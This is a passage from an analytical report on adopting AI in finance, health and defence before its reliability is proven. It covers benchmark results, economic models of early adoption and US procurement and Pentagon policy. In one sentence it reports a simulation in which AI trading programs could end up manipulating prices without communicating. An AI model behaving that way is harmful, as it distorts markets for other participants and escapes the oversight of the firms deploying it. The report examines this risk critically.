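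Banks continue to monitor a model after they start using it. If a model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% do, the bank has to find out whether the economy changed or the model was wrong. It may then adjust the model, restrict its use or replace it. The bank may also validate the model again when it introduces a new product or takes on a new type of customer.

The US agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the replacement still discusses validation and monitoring, but a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that it covers conventional AI models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which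 are systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. The OCC excluded these because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and they are also the technology that banks have had the least time to learn how to validate. Banks remain subject to general laws on safe banking and fair lending, and in April the agencies were planning to ask for information on how banks use AI.

British regulators have not made the same exception. The model risk principles that the Bank of England's supervisory arm published in 2023 apply regardless of the technology a model uses. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that banks and insurers at discussions in late 2025 broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules.

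In the 2024 survey, 88% of firms that used AI said they monitored measures such as accuracy and sensitivity. Those answers are hard to check because banks rarely publish their validation reports, and outside researchers normally can't test a bank's fraud model as they did Epic's sepsis model. The case for these older systems therefore rests more on firms' incentives and procedures than on published results.

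### The spread of generative AI

In 2024, 75% of the firms that the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind tools such as chatbots, made up 17% of uses, and firms rated 71% of those uses as low in importance. Forty-six percent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because some of it came from outside suppliers.

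The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI, and that generative AI made up 56% of their systems. That share appears to have tripled in two years, although the earlier figure was for "foundation models", which is not quite the same category. The regulators also caution that the survey's scope and the mix of firms changed.

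The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Neither figure for overall adoption describes the typical financial business. They probably differ from the 21% mostly because the surveys covered different mixes of firms, since larger firms across the economy were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to use AI.

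The largest banks have made language models widely available to their staff. JPMorgan said in 2025 that more than 200,000 employees had access to LLM Suite, its internal platform. Morgan Stanley said in 2024 that 98% of its financial adviser teams had adopted an assistant that answers questions from the bank's own research. In February 2026 CNBC reported that Goldman Sachs had turned to Anthropic's Claude to automate work in accounting and compliance.

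AI suppliers now build products for financial firms. Fortune's *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for large banks that runs on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT financial services* says that early work with Morgan Stanley and the investment bank Evercore led the company to start with investment banking and equity research. Announcements like these state how many people can use a tool or what it is for, but rarely include error rates.

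### Finance Agent

Vals AI, the company that compared legal research tools with lawyers, also tests models on the work of junior financial analysts. In its Finance Agent benchmark, models answer questions about public companies using tools that search official filings and the web. One question in an earlier version was how much the number of shares Netflix bought back changed from the last quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2024. The model had to find two annual reports, add up three months of buybacks from each and calculate the change, a fall of 79%.

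When Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark appeared in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.3%, according to The Decoder. In May 2026, the best score on a revised set of questions was 64.4%, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026). In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led version 2 with 65.4%, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026). Version 2 is much harder, as the scores of models that took both tests show, so the one-point rise since May understates progress.

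| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 60.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 65.4% |

Version 2 replaced the easier question categories, allowed less leeway on rounding and changed the grading. On this harder test, Gemini 4 Argon scored 14 points more than Claude Opus 4.7, the leader in May. Vals AI has since replaced version 2 with version 2.1, which starts another separate series of scores.

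The 65.4% figure includes partial credit, so it also doesn't mean that about a third of the answers were wrong. A panel of three language models checks each answer against a list of points. An answer that gets an essential fact or number wrong scores zero, while one that gets the essentials right loses marks for smaller omissions. A failed check could be a badly wrong company valuation that might ruin a deal, or a figure just outside the permitted rounding that might not matter at all.

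Vals AI also reports how often an answer passes every check. It gives the best result as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another. By either figure, close to half of the leading model's answers failed at least one check, and a banker who received them would not know which ones needed correction.

Accuracy varies widely with the type of work. The best model scored 84.8% on comparing a company's results with forecasts, but no model exceeded 34.5% on financial modeling, such as working out whether one company could afford to buy another. In FinMaster, another finance benchmark, accuracy falls similarly on work with many steps.

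GPT-6 Astra scored 53.5% on version 2 and ranked 34th of 81 models. OpenAI's new product for banks uses this model but adds licensed financial data that the benchmark did not supply, so the product may do considerably better than the model did in the test. A bank would have to test the product itself to find out.

### BankerToolBench

Finance Agent's questions have definite answers, but junior investment bankers spend much of their time making spreadsheets, slides and memos. Lau and colleagues designed BankerToolBench to test whether AI can produce these. Most of the team works for Handshake AI, which supplies experts to AI developers. They built the benchmark with 502 current and former investment bankers and used a survey of 322 bankers to help choose a realistic mix of tasks.

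The benchmark has 100 tasks, which took bankers five hours on average and up to 21 hours. In a typical one, a senior banker asks for a valuation or a presentation for a client, and the AI agent has to find the data and deliver finished files. Bankers wrote about 150 pass-or-fail criteria for each task, with weights from 1 for something nice to have to 10 for something critical. An AI grader applies them. It agreed with human graders 88% of the time, slightly more often than the human graders agreed with one another. The score for each task is

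100 × (weight of the criteria passed) / (weight of all criteria).

Work can score high even when it contains an error that would stop a bank from sending it to a client. For example, if the criteria for a task have a total weight of 750, work that fails only one critical criterion scores 98.7. Lau and colleagues therefore also asked bankers to rate some of the work, and used those ratings to set a pass mark meant to identify work that needed light edits at most. The table shows how GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models they tested, did by different standards.

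| Standard | Share of GPT-5.4's work that met it |
|---|---|
| Bankers would send it without changes | 0% |
| It passed every critical criterion | 2% |
| It reached the pass mark | 16% |
| It reached the pass mark on all three attempts | 13% |

Only 2% of the work passed every critical criterion, so most of the work that reached the pass mark must have contained a critical failure. Some of these failures may take a banker only minutes to fix once they are found.

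Other failures ranged from trivial to serious. One set of slides used Netflix's red where the bank's style called for blue. Another gave the same company's revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201 billion on the next. One merger model added $75 million of cost savings to revenue, which overstated the combined company's sales. Claude Opus 4.6 produced promising spreadsheets but entered many key values as fixed numbers instead of formulas, so if a banker changed an assumption, some results might not update.

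The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports that more than half of the bankers would still use the AI's work as a starting point. This is consistent with the 0% figure, because a flawed draft can save time. But checking 150 details in someone else's spreadsheet also takes time, and the main results don't include how long bankers needed to bring the work up to standard.

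Newer models do better. LLM Stats' *BankerToolBench* lists a score of 76% for MiniMax M3, while the best model in the original paper failed nearly half of the criteria. The two tests may have used different setups, and developers can also train models for this kind of task. Lau and colleagues trained a small model on 80 of the tasks, which raised its score on the other 20 from 1% to 13%.

Tests from Mercor, another company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI, also show higher scores. In its *Best AI models for investment banking analysts* (2026), the leading model averaged 73.2% in September. *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* reports a best first-attempt pass rate of 71.3%, compared with 16% in BankerToolBench. Newer models explain some of the difference, but Mercor's tasks are also shorter. In the version of its agent test that Lau and colleagues examined,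 the banking tasks took people about 1.4 hours and usually had fewer than three grading criteria.

### How much firms let generative AI do

If a bank had let GPT-5.4 send work straight to clients in spring 2026, the reliability gap would have been far larger than the usual gap for a fraud model that the bank validates and monitors. Newer models have narrowed it, but even the top-scoring model on the Finance Agent benchmark makes too many mistakes to work unchecked on a major deal. Searching documents and preparing drafts require less reliability if someone competent checks the result.

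Most firms in the 2026 British survey seem to keep to these easier uses. DIGIT reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, make payments or approve outcomes for customers. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, says JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. It also describes a simulation by Wharton researchers in which trading programs could end up manipulating prices without communicating. A bank that validated only its own program could miss such manipulation.

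There is much less evidence about uses between drafting and full autonomy. Almost half of the firms (46%) had agents that could take actions within fixed rules. Finance Agent and BankerToolBench test research and documents, so they don't measure how often such an agent updates the wrong record or closes an alert it should have passed to a person. The firms could find out by tracking their agents' actions, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their AI, although 94% had a company-wide AI policy.

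## When is it reasonable to adopt before reliability is proven?

Adopting a system before anyone has shown it to be reliable can be reasonable. A bank may save enough on routine work to cover the cost of some extra errors, and a hospital may have no other way to learn how a tool performs on its own patients. Economists have modeled such choices and derived fairly precise conditions under which early adoption is worthwhile.

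### The basic decision rule

The simplest approach compares what a system saves with what its extra mistakes cost. An institution should adopt if

saving per case > (AI's error rate − current error rate) × loss per error.

Suppose AI saves $20 per case but makes mistakes in 5% of cases, compared with 3% for staff. The institution should adopt it if a mistake costs less than $1,000, because the extra mistakes then cost less than $20 per case on average. For example, the extra mistakes cost an average of $10 per case if each one costs $500, and $40 per case if each one costs $2,000.

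Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use similar arithmetic to choose between language models, putting a dollar price on mistakes, delays and refusals to answer. On hard mathematics questions, models that reason at length before answering were better value once a mistake cost more than one cent. An institution that picks a cheaper, weaker model to save money could therefore easily lose more through errors than it saves.

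The rule leads to a different decision when someone else pays for part of the damage. If the institution bears only 40% of the $2,000 loss, the extra mistakes cost it $16 per case. It still saves $20, so it adopts and gains $4. Customers, patients or other outsiders bear the remaining $24, leaving society $20 worse off per case. The institution's actual share depends on the law and contracts.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find the same problem in a model of a whole economy. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too fast. The wrong fields may also adopt first, because a use that is very harmful to society may do little harm to the firms that adopt it.

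Insurance also shifts losses, but an insured firm pays for them through its premiums. It can help a firm that would gain from AI on average but could not survive one unusually large loss, a danger that the basic rule does not account for. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which a language model made the decisions for 300 firms. By the end, 84% of the firms had adopted AI when insurance was available, compared with 75% when it was not, and the average number of bankruptcies was 1.3 with insurance and 4.3 without. These figures come from only three pairs of simulation runs, so they are not a forecast for real firms.

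Institutions rarely know a new system's error rate in advance. This can be a reason to find out more before committing, though it is not enough reason to refuse the system. Suppose a mistake costs $500, staff make one in 3% of cases, and the AI saves $20 per case before counting mistakes. The buyer thinks the AI's error rate is equally likely to be 3% or 9%. Adopting gains $20 per case if the rate is 3% and loses $10 if it is 9%, for an average gain of $5. A buyer who learned the rate first would adopt only if it was 3%, for an average gain of $10. Learning the rate is therefore worth $5 per case, minus the cost of testing and any savings lost in the meantime. If the remainder is positive, it is better to test first, even though adopting immediately would also produce an average gain.

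### Trying, waiting and committing

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying AI fully now, running a small pilot, and waiting. Tewari, who works at an investment firm focused on AI, uses real options theory, which treats the ability to postpone a decision as valuable. Full deployment earns money immediately, but the company adopting AI can't recover the cost of installing the system. Waiting costs nothing and lets the company decide after it has seen the next generation of AI. A pilot also lets the company decide then, and it builds skills such as preparing data and checking outputs, but it costs money and brings in no operating income.

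A pilot is better than waiting when

cost of the pilot < δ × expected increase in the value of the later decision,

where δ is a discount for having to wait. If the skills from a pilot would raise the expected value of that decision by $300,000 in today's money, the firm should pay up to $300,000 for it. A polished demonstration that teaches staff only the quirks of one soon-outdated model is worth almost nothing by this standard.

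Whether to deploy fully now depends heavily on how much of AI's future improvement the installed system could use without a new installation. The table shows some of Tewari's results, with today's AI capability set at 1. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from real firms.

| Expected future capability | Share of improvement captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
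| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

When the firm captures only 20% of the improvement, a pilot is the best choice at either rate of progress. Faster progress strengthens the case for postponing full commitment, because it raises the value of the pilot by 0.609 and the value of deploying now by only 0.114. With these numbers, faster progress favors waiting over immediate deployment whenever the chance that later deployment will be profitable exceeds 25%. If the firm can easily swap in better models, it should deploy now at either rate of progress. In practice swapping can be slow, and some hospitals kept Epic's original sepsis model for years after the better version came out.

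The model probably understates the value of some pilots because it assumes that a firm knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot. A pilot can also reveal that the system doesn't work, and that information was worth $5 per case in the earlier example. On the other hand, the model treats the ability to swap components as free, although a flexible system usually costs more to build. Tewari also warns that a pilot needs a rule for when to expand it and when to abandon it, or it can become a permanent expense.

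### Learning by use

Some faults appear only in real use. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that this can justify adopting AI sooner to find them. In Gans's model, a planner acting for society chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods without knowing whether it is harmful. If it is, wider use in the first period raises the chance of discovering the harm before the second.

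Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and causes damage of 3 per period if AI turns out to be harmful. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A planner who considered only one period would adopt if the chance of harm, μ, were below a third. If the planner can reverse adoption, the expected payoff of adopting fully at once is

1 − 3μ + 0.9 × (1 − μ).

The last term is the benefit of continuing to use AI in the second period, which happens only if it has proved harmless. The total is positive for μ up to about 49%, so the chance to learn justifies taking a considerably larger risk.

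If adoption is irreversible, the planner cannot undo any harm it causes, and adopting fully at once is best only if the chance of harm, μ, is below about 21%. At a 30% chance, for example, the planner should adopt fully if adoption is reversible, but at only about 59% of full scale if it is not.

The argument also requires that someone would notice the harm. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system is harmful, and nobody reports a problem in the first year. If there was a 50% chance that any harm would be noticed in that time, the chance that the system is harmful falls to about 18%. If there was only a 10% chance, it falls to about 28%. An institution that does not track results therefore learns very little from a year without complaints.

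Acemoglu and Lensman make the opposite assumption, that society learns about the dangers as time passes, however many firms have adopted. Early use then adds risk without adding information, so it is best to adopt slowly at first and faster as a disaster seems less likely. The right assumption depends on the kind of fault. Developers could have tested Maven's models on pictures of snow and discovered that they failed there before the models were used in a war. But it is hard to know how nurses will respond to hundreds of false alarms until they receive them.

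Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They model a regulator overseeing a firm that may ignore some of the harm it causes or gain more than its share of the benefits. The regulator does not know exactly what the firm has learned. They prove that the best guarantee against bad outcomes is a cap on how far the firm can scale up at each date, adjusted as new evidence arrives. Their model assumes that nobody can undo an expansion. A hospital group could apply the same idea by keeping a new tool on two wards until the results met a standard it had set in advance.

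### Pressure from rivals

Competition can give a firm good reason to adopt a system that loses money, because waiting may lose more. Tewari models this by subtracting a cost of delay from the value of waiting and of running a pilot. Suppose the firm expects a future capability of 1.8, would capture 20% of the improvement, and would lose 0.25 to competitors by not deploying now. Deploying then loses 0.098, compared with 0.133 for a pilot and 0.236 for waiting, so the firm's best choice is to deploy.

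The risk of falling behind justifies adopting AI before it is proven reliable only if delay does lasting damage. A firm might permanently lose customers to a faster competitor or lose the rights to valuable data. Buying a widely available chatbot a year late usually does much less harm.

Even when each firm is right to hurry, the industry as a whole may not gain. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models investment firms that keep spending more on AI although none of them gains a lasting advantage over the market. They continue because a firm that stopped upgrading would fall behind the others. Each firm also ignores that its AI uses up trading opportunities for others and makes the market more fragile. Together, the firms in the model adopt more AI than would be best for society.

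Some evidence also suggests that people in a race take risks without carefully weighing the consequences. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), more than 300 people played a game in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

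The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. In analyses they had not planned, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and that falling behind also tended to make players less cautious. Unplanned analyses of a game are weak evidence about banks or armies, but they suggest that claims of competitive pressure deserve scrutiny even when the people making them are sincere.

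Competition is a stronger reason for early adoption in militaries than in other fields, because a military that falls behind an enemy can lose lives and territory. Even then, a system that quickly picks the wrong targets may not provide the advantage that justified adopting it early. Courts have little reason to race one another, so competition is hardly a reason for a judge to use an untested tool.

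### Why an average score can mislead buyers

All these calculations need an error rate, and the average rate a buyer sees may differ from the rate its staff will experience. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares AI to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the AI has mastered, and the planks between them are its guesses about other tasks. The planks sag more over longer spans, meaning that the guesses are less reliable where the mastered tasks are farther apart.

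Suppose half of a bridge's spans are 2 meters long and half are 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but a walker spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. That is too long for someone who can safely cross spans of only up to 6 meters, though they might think the bridge is safe if they went by the simple average. Similarly, users meet an AI system's weak regions more often than a simple average suggests, because those regions cover more of the possible tasks.

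The size of the effect depends on how uneven the spans are. The chance of being on a particular span is proportional to its length, X, so the distance-weighted average is the mean of X² divided by the mean of X. In this case the mean of X² is (4 + 64) / 2 = 34, and 34 / 5 = 6.8. The mean of X² also equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so the distance-weighted average is

mean × (1 + CV²),

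where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The standard deviation here is 3 meters, so CV is 3/5 = 0.6 and the factor is 1 + 0.36 = 1.36.

A buyer who relies on the simple average will adopt whenever users can tolerate at least 5 meters, but users benefit only if they can tolerate at least 6.8. The buyer is therefore wrong when the tolerance is between 1 and 1.36 times the simple average. In Gans's main version of the model, the AI's known points fall at random, which makes CV equal to 1 and widens that range to between 1 and 2 times the average.

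This distortion remains if a model improves evenly. For example, doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 meters. The distance-weighted average would fall to 3.4 meters, which is safe for someone who tolerates 6, but it would still be 1.36 times the simple average.

### What the bridge model assumes

In Gans's model, all tasks lie along a single line, and the right answer changes along it as a random walk. The AI knows the exact answers at some points and makes the best possible guess between them. Its expected error is zero at the known points and, within each gap, largest halfway between neighboring known points. Users bring tasks from everywhere on the line and cannot tell where the gaps are. Their losses are proportional to the squared error.

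The warning about benchmarks depends mainly on the assumption that a benchmark gives every gap equal weight, regardless of how many real tasks fall into it. If testers sample tasks in proportion to how often users encounter them, the average is accurate. If users mostly bring common tasks that the developer has covered well, an equal-weight benchmark could make the system look worse than it is in practice. Gans offers no data on how often each case occurs.

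A system's average score can depend heavily on the mix of tasks. The top Finance Agent scores are 84.8% for comparing results with forecasts and 34.5% for financial modeling. A system with both scores would average about 60% if the two kinds of task counted equally, but about 45% for an analyst who asked four modeling questions for each question about forecasts.

### How uncertainty can cause too little adoption

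Uneven performance can also lead institutions to use AI less than they should. If a system's average performance is too poor for general use, a hospital or bank that cannot tell which tasks it handles well is right to avoid it, but loses the benefit of using it for those tasks. If the institution knew which tasks they were, it could use the system for them and avoid the rest.

Users often have to learn this from experience, but they can fall into what Gans calls the "abstention trap", where they avoid tasks they think the system does badly and so never discover that a new version does them well. A court that banned legal research tools after seeing the error rates measured in 2024, and never retested them, could miss real improvements. Gans assumes that a new version is never worse at any task, which makes users' caution seem more wasteful than it would be with real updates.

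How quickly users learn whether a system is reliable depends on how much their tasks vary. In a narrow workflow with stable templates, a few dozen checked results may help a lot in predicting how the system will handle the next case. When tasks vary widely, each result is little help in predicting the others, and users may overestimate or underestimate the system for a long time.

### Does the defense of early adoption hold?

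An institution can argue that adopting early saves money and lets it learn from use and keep up with its rivals. The models support this argument only under certain conditions, and outsiders can often look for signs that those conditions hold.

One condition is that the institution can stop using the system, as the University of Michigan did when it paused its sepsis alerts. However, switching off software does not undo what people did with it. A bank can usually release a payment that it wrongly blocked, but a court cannot give back months spent in jail, and nobody can reverse an air strike. When decisions cannot be undone, Gans's stricter limits for irreversible adoption apply, even if the software contract ends next month.

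Another condition is that the institution records outcomes in a way that would reveal mistakes. Kaiser Permanente's published quality scores for its AI scribe came from only 35 notes. If one note in 1,000 contained a dangerous error, reviewers who could recognize such errors would need to check about 3,000 notes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Doctors used the scribe in a hundred times that many visits, so Kaiser could have learned more by checking more notes without expanding the rollout. The much smaller trials at UCLA and Wisconsin gave better evidence of scribes' effects because they had comparison groups.

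Learning also can't justify every institution adopting at once. The first few hospitals to try a sepsis model can learn a great deal, provided they publish what they find, but the three-hundredth adds little new information and exposes more patients to the same faults. If hospitals had adopted Epic's original model mainly to learn, a much smaller rollout with published results would have worked better.

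The institution must also count losses that fall on other people, because otherwise a system can look profitable and still do more harm than good, as in the example with the 40% share. It must also decide in advance what result would make it stop, or staff may come to depend on a trial system before anyone has judged the results.

By these standards, early adoption is fairly easy to defend for card-fraud models, because banks learn quickly about most mistakes and can correct many of them. The scribe trials were also reasonable experiments, but they do not justify the much wider use of scribes already under way. For Maven, the Scarlet Dragon exercises were a sensible way to learn, but the system's use in the Iran war was not a reversible trial. Defending that use therefore depends on how accurate the system already was, which the public does not know.

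## How do purchasing rules and incentives favour early adoption?

Institutions often buy AI from outside suppliers, and how they buy it affects how much they learn about its reliability before adopting it. The most detailed evidence comes from the US government. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and by the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates deals for the whole government. Auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to early 2025 and interviewed the officials in charge. They chose the cases for variety, so the review shows how purchases can go wrong but not how often they do.

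### Deciding what to buy

Normally an agency writes down what it needs a system to do, suppliers compete to provide it, and the agency later tests the product against the same requirements. But sometimes a supplier adds a feature the agency didn't ask for. GSA, for example, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot. The supplier gets a more attractive product and the agency gets a new feature with little effort, but an agency that never specified what a chatbot should do has no standard to test it against.

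Pentagon officials told GAO that they first funded Project Maven without well-defined requirements in order to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. They later found that they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables, and they are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. This is good evidence that a purchasing decision let the Pentagon adopt AI before measuring its performance.

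Officials also said they had too few data scientists and engineers. A VA team buying AI to help assess benefits claims struggled to set criteria for choosing between bidders. A buyer in that position has to rely heavily on what bidders say about their own products.

### Choosing a contract

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook of almost 2,000 pages. VA leaders said that awarding a contract under these rules can take two years, by which time an AI model may be several generations old. Officials therefore look for faster routes, which can leave them with less control.

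The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities plan for disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA used an existing one, but under its terms FEMA could not require the supplier to test the system after the award. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026.

The Pentagon can bypass its usual purchasing rules by using "other transaction agreements", which Congress allows for research, prototypes and some later production. These appeal to technology companies that don't want to adopt the government's accounting methods or give up rights to their inventions. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. If a supplier won its prototype agreement competitively and completed the work successfully, the Pentagon can move to production without another competition. The officials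 who sponsored the prototype may therefore help decide whether it succeeded, even though a failure would reflect badly on them. GAO warns that these agreements can reduce accountability and transparency.

### Testing and renewal

In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write testing and monitoring into their AI contracts. It also encouraged them to test products before buying, using data that resembles their own work and that the supplier cannot see. But officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) told auditors that no universal tests for AI exist yet, so each agency has to design its own.

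Some agencies do test AI before committing to it. The Maven team gave several suppliers small contracts and tested their products before awarding larger ones. VA tried a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, and dropped it in January 2023 because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. That purchase worked as it should have, except that VA never recorded what it had learned. It was buying other AI for suicide prevention at the time.

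FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage in aerial images had trouble distinguishing between types of homes. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions that its training images did not cover. They told the supplier but left no record for colleagues, and FEMA renewed the arrangement for another year. At renewal, the people who know a system best are usually its users and its supplier, who both have reasons to keep it. None of the four agencies required staff to record lessons from AI purchases, but all four agreed to change this after GAO recommended it.

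### Prices near zero

A high price can make a buyer cautious. One company asked for about $300,000 per vehicle per year to license targeting software for a new Army combat vehicle, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Army refused and looked for something cheaper.

Chatbot suppliers, by contrast, offered their products to federal agencies for almost nothing. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each. About two weeks later it announced a price of $0.47 for Google's Gemini, which GSA (2025) said would speed up the adoption of AI across government. Anthropic made a similar offer for Claude. Ordinary pricing has since begun to replace these offers.

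| Product | Introductory price per agency | What followed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 for one year | 50% off usage-based prices |
| Claude | $1 | 40% off usage-based prices |
| Gemini | $0.47 for one year | Extended again in November |

GSA is the source for the new ChatGPT terms, and MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reports that the deal runs to the end of 2028. Wilkinson (2026) reports the terms for Claude in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, and Will (2026) reports the Gemini extension in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

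When a chatbot costs $1, an agency has little reason to ask whether it is worth the money. A $50,000 test looks hard to justify next to that price, even though a wrong answer does as much harm as one from a more expensive chatbot. The agency still has to pay for training and for staff time spent checking the output.

These prices probably brought in some agencies that would otherwise have waited, but no published figure shows how many. The trade publication FedScoop reported in August 2026 that the deals had nearly removed the barrier to entry "by design". OpenAI said they had helped start partnerships with dozens of federal organizations. A GSA official said the AI offers had saved the government $1.4 billion. If that figure compares the offers with normal prices, it overstates the benefit, because an agency that would never have paid the normal price did not save the difference.

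A cheap first year can also make it harder for an agency to stop using a tool. Under Google's terms, customers who renewed would have to pay a price per user, so an agency whose staff had come to rely on Gemini would have to pay that price or remove it. The new ChatGPT and Claude deals are easier to leave because they charge for actual use and have no minimum. An agency can stop paying at any time, although its staff may by then have reorganized their work around the tool.

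### The Pentagon's rules for speed

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy calls military AI a race and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but it does not estimate either risk.

The strategy orders the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to arrange a schedule with suppliers that "enables" deployment of the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It also makes this a primary criterion for buying models, so a supplier that wants more time for testing could lose business to one that doesn't. The 30-day provision, the strategy's best known, is often described as a rule that the military must field every new model within that time, which is slightly broader than the text.

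Thirty days is enough to run benchmarks or a short exercise, but not a long trial like the University of Wisconsin's study of AI scribes, which took 24 weeks. But newer models are often more reliable, and a long approval process can leave staff using an older model with known faults. The best compromise may be to prepare the tests before a model comes out and have evaluators ready to run them. The Pentagon was short of evaluators, because most posts in its Responsible AI division were vacant and Hegseth had already cut the staff who oversee weapons testing.

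The strategy also sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. In remarks published in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks". There is no public list of the board's waivers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has waived any tests or has mostly removed pointless paperwork.

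Less prominent provisions may matter as much because they affect budgets. The department will measure how quickly and widely its units use AI, and will base future funding mainly on usage and "mission impact". Officials will also review the funding of any exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI. A commander who doubts that a tool is ready therefore has a financial reason to use it anyway. Measures of mission impact could counteract this incentive if they included errors, but the strategy does not define those measures.

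### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies on June 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". It gives them 120 days to update their purchasing procedures so they can quickly adopt models from several suppliers.

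The same memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. It gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods, and it calls for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the memorandum also aims to protect models from foreign theft and manipulation.

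In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials disagree about how to read the memo. Vinh Nguyen, who led responsible AI at the National Security Agency, argues that it requires speed and safeguards together. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with President Biden's policy than change, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the memo.

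Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, support much of the removal of barriers but object that the Pentagon has not expanded its ability to evaluate AI at the same pace. In May it increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. It also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's priority projects. Kane and Chaudhry say the June memorandum requires deployment within a month, but the 30-day target appears only in the January strategy.

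### The case for moving fast

Supporters of rapid adoption argue that delay is itself a military risk. Radha Plumb, who used to run the Pentagon's digital and AI office, and Horowitz contend in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) that the military competition between the United States and China depends on which side adopts AI more widely. They describe a department with many successful pilots that never expand, and they reject the idea that faster adoption must be less responsible.

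Their most convincing examples are administrative. AI could draft a contract in hours instead of weeks, or predict which aircraft will need repairs, and staff could correct many of its mistakes before they did serious harm. They also cite a program that connects data across military command centers. It was widely criticized, but 18 months later it had a basic working version, and six months after that it was in use worldwide. They call its AI tools "validated" and accurate but give no error rates, so the example is better evidence of speed than of reliability.

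The argument for early adoption is strongest where the current method is bad, because each month of delay also does harm. But that doesn't mean testing is the right thing to cut. VA leaders blamed slow purchasing on market research and an approval process that can take up to a year. If the Pentagon's delays have similar causes, it could save far more time by shortening approvals than by dropping a two-week exercise that might reveal how often a system picks the wrong target.

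### Products from existing suppliers

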